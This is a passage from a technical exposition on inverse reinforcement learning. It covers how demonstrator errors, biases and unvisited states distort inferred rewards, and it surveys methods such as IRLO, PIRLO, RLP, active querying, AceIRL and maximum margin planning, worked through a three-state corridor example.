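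The construction restates the recorded policy as a reward by making every departure from it lose exactly 1. It therefore satisfies even the strict inequalities usually required to rule out trivial rewards. If left is recorded in state 2 of the corridor, going right there has a reward of −1. This reward fits the data perfectly, but a learner that starts in state 1 and maximises it moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 and earns nothing under the true reward.

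More generally, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that when a demonstrator's rationality is unknown, its policy does not determine its reward and planning method. The 0/−1 reward belongs to one pair that fits the policy, in which the demonstrator plans perfectly and wants to take exactly the actions it takes. The paper also shows that a preference for simple explanations cannot distinguish the true pair from others that would badly mislead a learner. Observing the agent in more environments does not resolve this either, although it helps with ordinary reward ambiguity. The observer has to make an assumption about how the demonstrator errs that the behaviour alone cannot supply.

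For example, if someone always drives home the long way out of habit, an observer who assumes they act optimally would infer that they enjoy the long way.

In the corridor, suppose the true reward is (0.5, 0, 1) and the demonstrator is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.4 instead of 0.9. Staying in state 1 is worth 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 to it, while being in state 2 and heading for state 3 is worth 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, so it stays. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 applies the constraint 10R1 ≥ R2 + 9R3. With R2 at 0, the observer infers that the reward in state 1 is at least nine tenths of the reward in state 3, when it is actually half. The observer has mistaken impatience for a high reward in state 1, and more visits to state 1 would reinforce the error.

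*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example on a grid with a near reward and a far one. The demonstrator plans at most four steps ahead, so it doesn't consider the far reward and heads for the near one. An observer who models the demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational concludes that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one.

### How quickly the risk grows

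A single recorded action that is strictly worse than the best one removes the true reward from the feasible set. If the recorded policy takes such an action in state s, the policy's value at s is at most that action's optimal Q-value, which is below the optimal value of s, so the policy isn't optimal under the true reward.

If each recorded action has an independent 1% chance of being wrong in this sense, the chance that the recorded actions in all N states are right is 0.99^N.

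| Number of states | Chance of at least one wrong constraint |
|---|---|
| 3 (the corridor) | 3% |
| 25 (a 5 × 5 grid) | 22% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 256 (a 16 × 16 grid) | 92% |
| 400 (a 20 × 20 grid) | 98% |

The demonstrator would have to make only about one error in 7,800 actions to bring the risk at 400 states down to 5%. Few human demonstrators are that reliable.

The calculation suits slips and recording errors better than biases, because the errors a bias causes aren't independent from state to state. One false belief about whether a passage is blocked might cause fifty wrong actions, or none if the passage leads nowhere useful.

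### When an error does little harm

A wrong action either excludes a reward or doesn't, but the resulting harm varies in degree. When two actions have exactly equal value, as staying in state 1 and leaving it do under the reward (0.9, 0, 1), either choice is optimal and the record contains no error.

A wrong action in the record does less harm when the two actions are nearly equal in value. Suppose the true reward is (0.89, 0, 1), so that leaving state 1 is very slightly better, but the record shows the demonstrator staying. The constraint 10R1 ≥ R2 + 9R3 excludes the true reward, because 8.9 is less than 9, but raising the first entry by 0.01 would satisfy it. With the original reward of (0, 0, 1), the same entry would have to rise by 0.9. The linear program can't distinguish these cases because it receives the same record in both. A learner that follows the record and stays in state 1 loses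 0.09 out of a possible 8.99 in the first case, and all of a possible 8.1 in the second.

The effect of an error also depends on how often it recurs. In the original corridor, going left once in state 2 and acting correctly afterwards lowers the return from that state by 1.71. A demonstrator that starts in state 1 and reaches state 2 one step later therefore loses 0.9 × 1.71 ≈ 1.54 from a single slip. A demonstrator that always goes left in state 2 comes back to it every second step, for a discounted total of 4.74 visits, and loses 4.74 × 1.71 ≈ 8.1, its entire possible return. The first algorithm can't distinguish the two because it takes a policy as input, so it treats a single slip as the action the demonstrator always takes in that state.

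Arora and Doshi advise against scoring an inferred reward by comparing it number by number with the true one, since very different numbers can lead to the same best policy. Counting the states where two policies disagree isn't much better, because a mistake in one state can ruin the whole task. They prefer the inverse learning error, which is the difference in value, under the true reward, between the demonstrator's policy and the policy learned from the inferred reward. The error is zero whenever both policies are optimal, even if they choose different actions. Computing it requires the true reward, so researchers can use it only in tests where they set the reward themselves.

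### Experiments with known errors

Few experiments add errors to a record and then apply the per-state constraints. In *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chaosheng Dong and Yijia Wang used Ng and Russell's 5 × 5 grid and replaced the correct action with "down" in up to four states. Their method searches for a policy that some reward can explain and that is as close as possible to the record. It does this by trying replacement actions in a limited number of states and solving an optimisation problem for each combination. It recovered the true reward exactly with up to three wrong actions, and with four the average error per state was 0.0035. The learned policy was optimal every time.

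This result is good, but the conditions were favourable. The wrong actions were always in adjacent squares along the bottom row, starting from the agent's first square. The method also favoured rewards with few non-zero entries, which suits the true reward, since it has exactly one. The search requires a lot of computation, because choosing any four of the 25 states and assigning each one of four actions gives about 3.2 million combinations.

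Dong and Wang also ran the test on a continuous square divided into cells, where the average error rose with the number of wrong states.

| Wrong states | 10 × 10 cells | 20 × 20 cells | 30 × 30 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.117 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.107 |

On the finest grid, three quarters of the error was already present with a perfect record. The scale is also misleading because the true reward is 1 on 4% of the square and 0 elsewhere. A reward of zero everywhere would therefore have an average error of only 0.04, lower than any figure in the table. Unlike a zero reward, the fitted rewards peak in the correct corner, but the average error does not reflect this. Arora and Doshi describe this weakness of comparing rewards number by number.

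Most other experiments use maximum entropy IRL or a related method. These methods allow for some mistakes by the demonstrator and fit the reward by likelihood, so their results can't show how the original linear program would perform. But the results do show which kinds of error are hard to handle even for methods that allow for mistakes.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, Perdikis (2023) compared three kinds of noise on a 5 × 5 grid. He generated 200 trajectories at a time and repeated each test 100 times. In one test, the demonstrator took a random action with some probability at each step. In another, he distorted the policy at randomly chosen state-action pairs, so all 200 trajectories shared the same flaws. In the third, most demonstrators were sound and a fraction were badly wrong. He then checked whether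 a learner using the inferred reward reached the goal, and how much that reward differed from the one inferred from clean data.

| Noise | Lowest level at which a learner missed the goal | Largest average change in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.7 (2 runs of 100) | 120% |
| Shared flaws in the policy | 0.05 | About 35% |
| Some bad trajectories | None, with up to 80% bad | Just over 60% |

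The shared flaws changed the reward least and the behaviour most, so a small numerical change in the reward is not necessarily harmless. The tolerance for random actions probably comes partly from the set-up. Each trajectory ran until it reached the goal or had taken 25,000 steps, so even a very erratic demonstrator ended up in the right corner.

Beliaev and Pedarsani found the same pattern in a larger test. They simulated 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, each with five demonstrators and 100 random seeds. Maximum entropy IRL performed well with imprecise demonstrators but did worse as their accuracy fell. In one grid with three rewarding corners, the demonstrators' bias led them to visit the top left corner too often, and the method overestimated that corner's reward. The method must match how often the demonstrators visit each state, so a bias they share carries over into the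 inferred reward.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gradually varied the size of a simulated demonstrator's bias. On three grids, an agent could take a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal with a larger, unknown reward. Some demonstrators underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed they had neither bias. In every case, the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the bias changed the demonstrator's behaviour only a little, and it grew at most in proportion to that change.

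Hong and colleagues saw much the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, with simulated players who misjudged their engines or were still learning. They also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the observer's model moved from a near-perfect player towards one trained to copy these people. They also proved that specially constructed small biases can cause very large errors, but they saw no such effect in these tests.

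Chan and colleagues simulated several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, in 20 random environments with 64 candidate rewards each. An observer that treated a biased demonstrator as merely noisy could end up with less accurate beliefs about the reward than it started with. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than assuming only noise.

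The two teams probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Hong and colleagues measured the error in the best estimate of one unknown number, and a reward with a single adjustable number leaves little scope for inferring goals the demonstrator doesn't have. Chan and colleagues scored the probability that the observer gave to the true reward. An observer who is certain of a nearly correct reward would score very badly on this measure, but well on the one Hong and colleagues used.

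Chan and colleagues also found that errors can help an observer infer the reward if the observer knows what form they take. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, so the observer scored 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 of a blind guess (lower is better). A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when its reward put enough weight on speed, and the observer's score fell to 0.690. To learn this much, the observer had to know how far ahead the driver planned.

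## States the demonstrator rarely or never visits

The errors described so far all occurred in records that gave an action for every state, but records of real behaviour have few actions for some states and none for others. A few visits to a state give the observer some evidence about the demonstrator's choices there, though it may be misleading. The observer has no such evidence for states the demonstrator has never visited, and more demonstrations of the same kind may never provide any.

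Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions and picks the wrong one 10% of the time, independently on each visit. The observer records whichever action it has seen more often.

| Visits to the state | Chance that the majority action is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 11 | 0.03% |

On a 5 × 5 grid where the observer has seen each state once, the chance of at least one wrong entry is 93%. With eleven visits to each state, voting lowers that chance to 0.7%. Voting reduces errors from independent slips but not from a consistent bias. Methods that average features along trajectories are also prone to error when the sample is small.

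But visits are rarely spread evenly. If the demonstrator enters a state in 1% of its trajectories, the chance that 100 trajectories all miss it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. It takes 299 trajectories to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, and about 1,100 to collect eleven visits on average. If there are ten such states, entered independently, 100 trajectories visit all ten only about 1% of the time.

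A more skilled demonstrator can leave larger gaps in the data, because it avoids bad states and so never shows how to get out of them. If every demonstration in the corridor starts in state 2, an optimal demonstrator moves right to state 3 and stays there. State 1 never appears in the data, even with a million trajectories.

### Why a guess does not fill the hole

Ng and Russell's first algorithm needs an action for state 1, so the observer has to guess one. Suppose it guesses left. The constraints are then the same as when the recorded action in state 1 was wrong, and 10R1 ≥ R2 + 9R3 excludes the true reward, (0, 0, 1). At λ = 0, the three margins add up to 2R3 − 2R2, which doesn't depend on R1. The program sets R2 to −1 and R3 to 1, and leaves R1 free to take any value between 0.8 and 1. State 1 therefore gets close to the highest possible reward, although the demonstrations contain no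 information about it.

Guessing the action "right" would be correct here, but only by luck. Declaring both actions acceptable also restricts the reward, because both can be optimal in state 1 only if states 1 and 2 have equal value. This requires 10R1 = R2 + 9R3, which the true reward does not satisfy either.

Dropping only the constraint for state 1 still leaves the observer guessing what the demonstrator would do there. The constraint for state 2 compares V3 with V1, and V1 depends on that action. The constraint is R3 ≥ R1 if the demonstrator would stay in state 1, and 1.9R3 ≥ R1 + 0.9R2 if it would leave. At λ = 1.5, the program returns (−1, 0, 1) if the observer guesses "stay" and (0, −1, 1) if the observer guesses "leave".

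The second guess also allows rewards that the visible behaviour contradicts, such as (0.9, −1, 0.5). Under this reward, going right from state 2 is worth 3.5, while going left and staying in state 1 is worth 7.1. The demonstrator went right, yet the reward satisfies the constraint, because the constraint is calculated as if an agent in state 1 always leaves at once.

Zhu and colleagues avoided guessing in their snake experiment by replacing exits from the visited states with walls, but this discards evidence about the unvisited states. If a wall separates state 2 from state 1, a demonstrator in state 2 cannot enter state 1, so its choice not to go there no longer counts as evidence against a high reward in state 1.

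### Optimal everywhere, or optimal from the start

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) traces the difficulty to how the feasible reward set is defined. Under the older definition, which the paper takes from *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021), a reward is feasible only if it makes the demonstrator's action best in every state, including states the demonstrator can never reach. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) uses the same definition.

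Lazzati and colleagues use the weaker test from the first section, which counts a reward as feasible if the demonstrator's policy earns the highest possible expected return from the actual starting states.

Their Theorem 3.1 turns this condition back into per-state constraints. A reward is feasible if and only if

Q^π̄(s, demonstrator's action) ≥ Q^π̄(s, a)

for every state s that the demonstrator visits, every action a, and every policy π̄ that copies the demonstrator in the visited states and does anything at all elsewhere. The unvisited states have lost their own constraints. They still matter for the constraints at visited states, because an alternative action may lead into them, but the observer no longer guesses what happens there. It requires the demonstrator's action to win against every continuation, including the best one. The left-hand side is the same for every π̄, since the demonstrator's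 own action never leads out of the states it visits.

The theorem covers tasks of fixed length, but the same argument works for the endless, discounted corridor. With all demonstrations starting in state 2, the visited states are 2 and 3:

- In state 3, the constraint is R3 ≥ R2, as before.
- In state 2, V3 must be at least V1 whether an agent in state 1 would stay or leave, so both R3 ≥ R1 and 1.9R3 ≥ R1 + 0.9R2 must hold.

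The last inequality follows from the other two, which leaves

R3 ≥ R1 and R3 ≥ R2.

State 3 is at least as good as either of the other states, but the demonstrations don't determine how the other two compare. The true reward meets this condition, and (0.9, −1, 0.5) correctly fails it. The set of rewards that meet it is exactly the union of those that fit the guess "left" in state 1 and those that fit the guess "right".

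This is enough for imitation, because a learner that starts in state 2 and maximises any reward with R3 strictly larger than R1 and R2 will go to state 3 and stay there. But constant rewards also satisfy the two inequalities, so the observer still needs a rule for avoiding trivial rewards.

The new definition is not enough for a learner that starts in a different state from the demonstrator. The reward (0.95, 0, 1) is feasible under this definition. In state 1, it makes staying worth 9.5 and leaving worth 9.05, so a learner that starts there stays and earns 0 under the true reward, when it could have earned 8.1. The older definition would have excluded this reward, given the demonstrator's complete policy.

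A change in the environment can cause the same failure without a new starting state. Suppose the floor becomes slippery, so going right from state 2 ends in state 1 half the time. Under the reward (0.95, 0, 1), the learner still goes right from state 2, but it stays in state 1 if it lands there. Its return under the true reward is 4.5, compared with 7.56 for a learner that keeps going right.

Knowing the demonstrator's action in every state would prevent both of these failures, but the example of the driver's swapped roads showed that it wouldn't guarantee transfer in general. Skalse proves a similar result for the discount factor. If a behavioural model predicts the same behaviour with or without potential shaping, the inferred reward may give the wrong policy under a different discount factor, even a nearly identical one, unless the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next.

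When demonstrators randomise their actions, unvisited states add to the ambiguity about the reward that reward shaping already causes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, the reward in states these demonstrators never visit can change arbitrarily without affecting their behaviour.

### When the transitions are missing too

The observer in these examples had a map of the corridor, so it knew that left from state 2 leads to state 1 even though the demonstrator never went left. In offline IRL, the observer has only a fixed dataset from which to estimate the map.

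Lazzati and colleagues give the observer two sets of trajectories, one from the demonstrator and one from a "behavioural" policy, which may try actions the demonstrator doesn't take. Even so, some actions in some states may never appear in either set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the observer then cannot learn the feasible set under either definition.

Two environments that differ only in an action the demonstrator never takes produce identical data but can have different feasible sets. In the corridor, the demonstrator's trajectories show only that right leads from state 2 to state 3 and then keeps the agent there. If left leads from state 2 to state 1, the reward (1, 0, 0) is not feasible, because the demonstrator passed up a reward of 1. If left always leads to state 3 as well, the demonstrator had no real choice and (1, 0, 0) is feasible. More demonstrations won't show where left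 leads, because the demonstrator always goes right.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore aim for two sets that the observer can learn. The inner set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal in every environment consistent with the observed transitions. The outer set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal in at least one such environment. The true feasible set lies between the two, and no learnable pair of sets encloses it more tightly.

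With only the demonstrator's trajectories, the inner set for the corridor is again R3 ≥ R1 and R3 ≥ R2. If state 3 is the best state, a demonstrator that gets there in one step and stays cannot do better, wherever the other actions lead. The outer set contains every reward, since left might lead to state 3 from everywhere. The observer can therefore confirm some rewards but can't rule any out. One exploratory trajectory in which left leads from state 2 to state 1 would remove (1, 0, 0) from the outer set, because under that reward going left would earn at least 0.9 and the demonstrator earned nothing.

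The older definition does much worse under the same treatment. If the behavioural policy misses at least one state at every time step, the inner set shrinks to what Lazzati and colleagues call "almost-constant" rewards. In an unseen state, any action might be the demonstrator's, so the definition requires every action to be optimal there. Those actions might also lead anywhere, so nearly all states must have the same value. In the corridor, having no data on state 1 forces all three states to have the same value. Only constant rewards remain, which excludes the true reward and discards what the observer had learned about the other states.

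### What a perfect demonstrator cannot show alone

The new definition also has a limit, which Lazzati and colleagues present under the heading "A Bitter Lesson". They consider the most common kind of dataset, which contains only trajectories from one deterministic demonstrator, and allow the reward to depend on the action. They prove that every reward in the inner set must then give the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state.

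An alternative action that nobody has tried might lead to exactly the same next states as the demonstrator's action. The two actions would then differ only in their immediate rewards. A reward in the inner set has to make the demonstrator's action at least as good as the alternative in this case and in every other possible case.

This rules out any reward under which the demonstrator gives something up now to gain more later. Suppose going right from state 2 earns −0.1, staying in state 3 earns 1 per step and everything else earns 0. Going right is worth −0.1 + 9 = 8.9 and is the best choice in the real corridor. But an observer who has never seen anyone go left must allow that going left might also lead to state 3, without the penalty, and so be worth 9. This reward is therefore excluded from the inner set. Since planning for later gain is much of what distinguishes a reward from a list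 of preferred actions, Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL from such data comes close to behaviour cloning and shares its limitations.

Knowing where another action leads solves this problem. They prove that if the observer knows where some other action leads, and it leads somewhere different, the inner set contains a reward that gives that action more immediate reward than the demonstrator's. In the corridor, seeing once that left leads to state 1 is enough. From state 1 the agent can reach state 3 on the next step at the earliest, so going left is worth at most 8.1, and the set again contains the toll reward.

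A reward in the inner set can still be wrong. The set always contains the 0/−1 reward from the previous section, which Lazzati and colleagues use to argue that an observer can always find at least one reward that fits.

A follow-up, *Reward Compatibility*, replaces the yes-or-no test with a number. For an optimal demonstrator, this number measures how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return under a candidate reward. When coverage is incomplete, the shortfall has a best case and a worst case. The outer set contains the rewards whose best-case shortfall is zero, and the inner set contains those whose worst-case shortfall is zero. The toll reward has a worst-case shortfall of 0.1, so an observer willing to tolerate that much could keep it, while the strict test treats it the same as a reward with a shortfall of 5.

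### IRLO and PIRLO

Lazzati and colleagues turn these definitions into two algorithms. The simpler one, IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), works as follows:

1. From the demonstrator's trajectories, list the states visited at each time step and the action taken in each.
2. From the behavioural trajectories, list every action tried in every state and estimate its transition probabilities from how often each next state followed.
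3. Treat these estimates as exact, leave the transitions of untried actions completely open, and form the inner and outer sets.

The sets are too large to write out, so the algorithm instead tests any reward the user proposes. It computes the highest and lowest Q-values that the open transitions allow and compares the demonstrator's action with the alternatives. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of actions, the length of the task and the square of the number of states.

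The number of demonstrations IRLO needs doesn't depend on how accurately the user wants to know the sets. It depends on the rarest state the demonstrator visits. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the chance of visiting that state in one trajectory and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For ρ = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 298, essentially the calculation at the start of this section. Accuracy matters only for the behavioural data, whose required number grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the sets.

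*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* reports a similar result for a method that picks a central point of the feasible set. When the demonstrator is optimal, estimating that point correctly reduces to identifying which states and actions the demonstrator visits.

Observing each state once is enough only because the theory assumes a deterministic, optimal demonstrator. IRLO records the action from any one trajectory that passes through the state. If the demonstrator chooses a wrong action 10% of the time, IRLO has a 10% chance of recording a wrong action for a state seen once. The algorithm handles states missing from the demonstrations but does not correct wrong actions, so it enforces a constraint based on a wrong action like any other.

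IRLO's transition estimates can also be wrong. Its sets are correct in the limit of unlimited data, but with a finite dataset the inner set may include rewards that aren't feasible. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, puts a margin of error around each estimated transition probability. It includes a reward in the inner set only if the reward passes under every environment within those margins, and excludes a reward from the outer set only if it fails under all of them. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimates at any sample size.

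Testing a reward against these sets exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so PIRLO uses a conservative approximation. For the inner set, it compares the demonstrator's action in the least favourable environment with the alternative in the most favourable one, even if no single environment is both. For the outer set, it does the reverse. This makes the inner set a little smaller and the outer set a little larger than necessary, which preserves the guarantee. The guarantee requires more data. The bound gains a term that grows with the sixth power of the task's length and in inverse proportion to how often the behavioural policy takes the rarest of the demonstrator's actions.

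Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO, which doesn't choose a reward itself, to sort rewards from other sources into feasible, infeasible and undecided. They illustrated this on recorded motorway driving. The undecided group may well be large in practice, as the corridor's outer set suggests, but the observer at least knows which conclusions rest on data.

### Lowering the reward where data are thin

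Zhao and colleagues also use pessimism, but apply it to the reward itself. Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), starts from the explicit formula for feasible rewards in the first section, which builds a reward from a choice of values V and penalties C. It fills in the formula with estimates of the transitions and of which actions the demonstrator takes. Then it subtracts a further penalty from the reward of each state-action pair. This penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits, and is largest for pairs that never appear in the data.

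The aim is an estimated reward that, with high probability, is nowhere higher than the true reward given by the same V and C. If a learner finds the best policy for this estimate, its return under the true reward is at least its return under the estimate, because the estimate is never too high. That return is at least what a truly optimal policy would earn under the estimate. So if the estimate is accurate to within ε along the optimal policy's path, the learner loses at most ε. Errors elsewhere don't matter as long as they are underestimates, because these keep the learner away from unvisited states, while an overestimate could attract it to them.

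The guarantee holds only if the data cover the state-action pairs that the policy in question visits. For each pair, Zhao and colleagues divide how often the policy takes it by how often it occurs in the data. The average of these ratios must stay below some number C*. If the policy always takes an action that the data contain in one trajectory out of a hundred, the ratio for that pair is 100. If the data never contain that action, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

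For a task of length H with S states, the number of trajectories RLP needs grows at most as H⁴S²C*/ε². Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, at least when there are no more states than actions. RLP's requirement is similar to that of ordinary reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, apart from an extra factor of at most about S. They therefore conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning in terms of the number of trajectories needed.

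The two kinds of pessimism suit different users. RLP produces rewards that a learner can safely maximise near the data, which is what an imitator needs. Lazzati and colleagues object that it still targets the older, every-state definition. With incomplete coverage, its rewards make the demonstrator only approximately optimal, and only if the data come from a policy sufficiently close to the demonstrator's. PIRLO gives exact statements about which rewards are feasible but leaves the user to choose one.

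RLP's penalty can also mislead an observer who is trying to learn what the demonstrator wants. In the corridor, state 1 would get a low reward because nobody has been there, and the observer couldn't tell from that reward alone whether the demonstrator dislikes the state or it is just missing from the record. The fixed penalty that Kim and colleagues place on state-action pairs none of their demonstrators visits can mislead in the same way.

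### Asking the demonstrator

If the demonstrator is available, the observer can ask what it would do in the missing state. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this idea to IRL. Their observer knows the transitions and starts with a prior probability distribution over rewards. It updates the distribution using the demonstrations so far, on the assumption that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, and then chooses a question:

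1. Draw a sample of rewards from the updated distribution and compute the policy each one implies.
2. In every state, see how widely the sampled policies disagree about the probability of each action. The measure of disagreement is entropy, which is zero when they all agree.
3. Ask for the demonstrator's action in the state with the highest average entropy, add the answer to the data and start again.

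The criterion is based on policies because uncertainty about the reward is often harmless. If all plausible rewards imply the same action in a state, there is no need to ask what to do there.

In the corridor with demonstrations from state 2, the remaining rewards all give the same optimal actions in states 2 and 3, apart from ties. In state 1, leaving is optimal under (0, 0, 1), but staying is optimal under (0.95, 0, 1). The observer therefore asks about state 1, and the answer "right" adds the constraint R2 + 9R3 ≥ 10R1. This one answer recovers the complete every-state set, which more demonstrations from state 2 could not do.

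An answer can be wrong. At a slip rate of 10%, the observer would have to ask eleven times to reach the 0.03% error rate in the table above. The demonstrator may also be less reliable in a state it normally avoids, since it has had little practice there.

Later work has refined the choice of question. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the entropy criterion can favor the wrong questions when the goal is for the learner to perform well. In one state, the best action may already be clear and only its exact probability uncertain, while in another, the best action is unknown. The learner should ask about the second state, but the first can have higher entropy. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses queries for whole trajectories from a chosen starting state instead of single actions.

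These methods need an estimate of the observer's uncertainty, and the standard ways to compute it are practical only when the states fit in a small table. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the uncertainty about Q-values in larger, continuous problems. In Lunar Lander, its method did substantially better with queries selected by either of two criteria from earlier work than with random queries.

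### Exploring to find out

An observer can ask about an arbitrary state only if it can put the demonstrator there or at least describe the state to it. A robot in an unfamiliar building can do neither, and it doesn't know where its actions lead. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses this case with AceIRL, an algorithm that has to reach a state to learn about it. At every step, it observes where its action led and what the demonstrator recommends.

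AceIRL keeps an upper bound on the error of the inferred reward for each state-action pair, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. A simple "greedy" version heads for wherever the accumulated uncertainty is greatest. The full version instead estimates how much a planned route would reduce the uncertainty, and counts only uncertainty that could affect policies that may still be optimal. Errors in the reward of a very hard-to-reach state have little effect on the return, so the full version puts little effort into exploring such states.

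The experiments measured how many samples each method needed to find a reasonably good policy. For the results in this table, the algorithm updated its exploration plan every 50 episodes in the first two tasks and after every episode in the third.

| Task | Sampling any state directly | Random exploration | Greedy AceIRL | Full AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
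| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

In Four Paths, only one of four long paths leads to a reward, and the greedy version did worse than random exploration. The full version explored best in both of the larger tasks, but it still needed five to six times as many samples as a method that could sample any state directly, because it had to travel to each state. In the small gridworld, random exploration reached every state quickly, so planning didn't help.

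Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm that explores. It first learns to reach every reachable part of the environment, then collects data and runs RLP on that data. In the bound on the number of trajectories, the number of actions replaces the coverage number C*, because the observer now controls the coverage.

Neither exploration nor questions can reveal the reward in states that no policy can reach. Villin and colleagues address this by changing the environment so that different states become reachable. Their method first requests demonstrations in each available environment, then repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They assume the demonstrator randomises in a known way, and prove that after the first phase the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations.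 In an environment outside that collection, some error may remain no matter how much data is collected, because some parts of the reward affect behaviour only there.

In tests on sets of 100 random mazes with three possible goals, the method learned fastest without the first phase that the proof requires. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator that can't reach a goal wanders evenly, which shows the observer that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. Similarly, if state 3 of the corridor were walled off, the demonstrator would move between states 1 and 2 without preferring either, revealing that R1 and R2 are equal. The observer can't learn this from an optimal demonstrator that walks straight to state 3.

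## Relaxing and averaging the constraints

Questions and exploration can supply missing actions, but they don't correct wrong ones. To handle wrong actions, the observer has to stop treating every recorded action as a condition the reward must meet. It can let a reward violate constraints for a penalty, or it can replace the per-state constraints with totals over whole trajectories, to which each state contributes only a part.

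### Violations at a price

A slack variable is a non-negative number that makes up the shortfall when a reward violates a constraint. The objective penalizes the total slack. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* writes Ng and Russell's constraints in this form, as a quadratic program. The double penalty in Ng and Russell's second algorithm has a similar effect.

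Allowing slack at each state keeps the true reward eligible, but the optimization may still not select it. With left recorded in state 2 of the corridor, the three margins are V2 − V1, V1 − V3 and V3 − V2, which sum to zero for any reward. If the objective penalizes a violation more than it rewards an equally large positive margin, every reward that produces a nonzero margin scores below zero. A constant reward scores zero, so the optimization selects it. The values still describe a policy that moves between states 1 and 2 forever, so one wrong entry still determines the result.

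Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, attached the slack to whole demonstrations instead. The reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ. For a policy π, let μ(π) be the list of its expected discounted feature totals, so that its return is w·μ(π). If each state of the corridor has its own feature, a demonstrator that starts in state 1 and always goes right has the totals (1, 0.9, 8.1). Leaving out a factor that adjusts for the length of the demonstrations, the program is

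minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ ζᵢ^q, summing over the n demonstrations,

subject to w·μᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ max over π of [w·μ(π) + Lᵢ(π)] for each demonstration i.

Here μᵢ holds the feature totals of demonstration i, ζᵢ is its slack, C sets how heavily slack is penalized, and q is 1 or 2. The loss Lᵢ(π) measures how much π differs from the demonstration. In route planning, it can be the number of map cells that π visits but the demonstrator didn't. A policy therefore has to be worse than the demonstration by a margin that grows as their routes diverge.

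This margin penalizes the zero reward. Suppose the loss in the corridor is 1 for every left turn, discounted like a reward. Staying in state 1 forever then has a loss of 10, so the zero reward requires a slack of 10. A reward of the form (0, 0, c) requires no slack once c reaches about 1.24.

An isolated mistake now has little effect. Under the true reward, a demonstration that goes left once in state 2 has a return 1.54 below the best policy's, so it needs a slack of 1.54, ignoring the margin. If the other 99 demonstrations are flawless, this adds only 0.015 to the average slack when q is 1. Averaging doesn't help when every demonstration repeats a mistake. If they all start in state 1 and move back and forth between states 1 and 2, a scaled-up version of (0, 1, −1) fits them all without slack, while under the true reward each one falls 8.1 short of the best policy.

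At the solution, each ζᵢ equals the shortfall of its demonstration, so a simple method can solve the program. A planner finds the best policy for the current reward plus the loss. The algorithm then compares that policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's and shifts the weights towards the features where the demonstrator's total is higher.

Ratliff and colleagues tested this on routes for outdoor robots. From one example path that followed a road on a satellite image, the method learned costs that kept a planner on roads in another part of the map. From a path that stayed among trees, it learned costs that kept the planner among trees. They also trained a classifier on laser data to predict the demonstrator's next step. The classifier was right 70% to 85% of the time, but the paths it produced matched the demonstrations poorly. Ratliff and colleagues aimed to imitate the demonstrator,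 and they said their method makes no assumption about whether a real underlying reward exists.

### Limits in the environment

Control engineers study a closely related problem, inverse optimal control, in which the unknown is usually a cost to minimise. In *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026), the demonstrator is a controller whose behaviour depends on a matrix of numbers called gains. If the observer has estimated the gains imprecisely, there may be no cost that reproduces them exactly, so the method minimises the squared mismatch.

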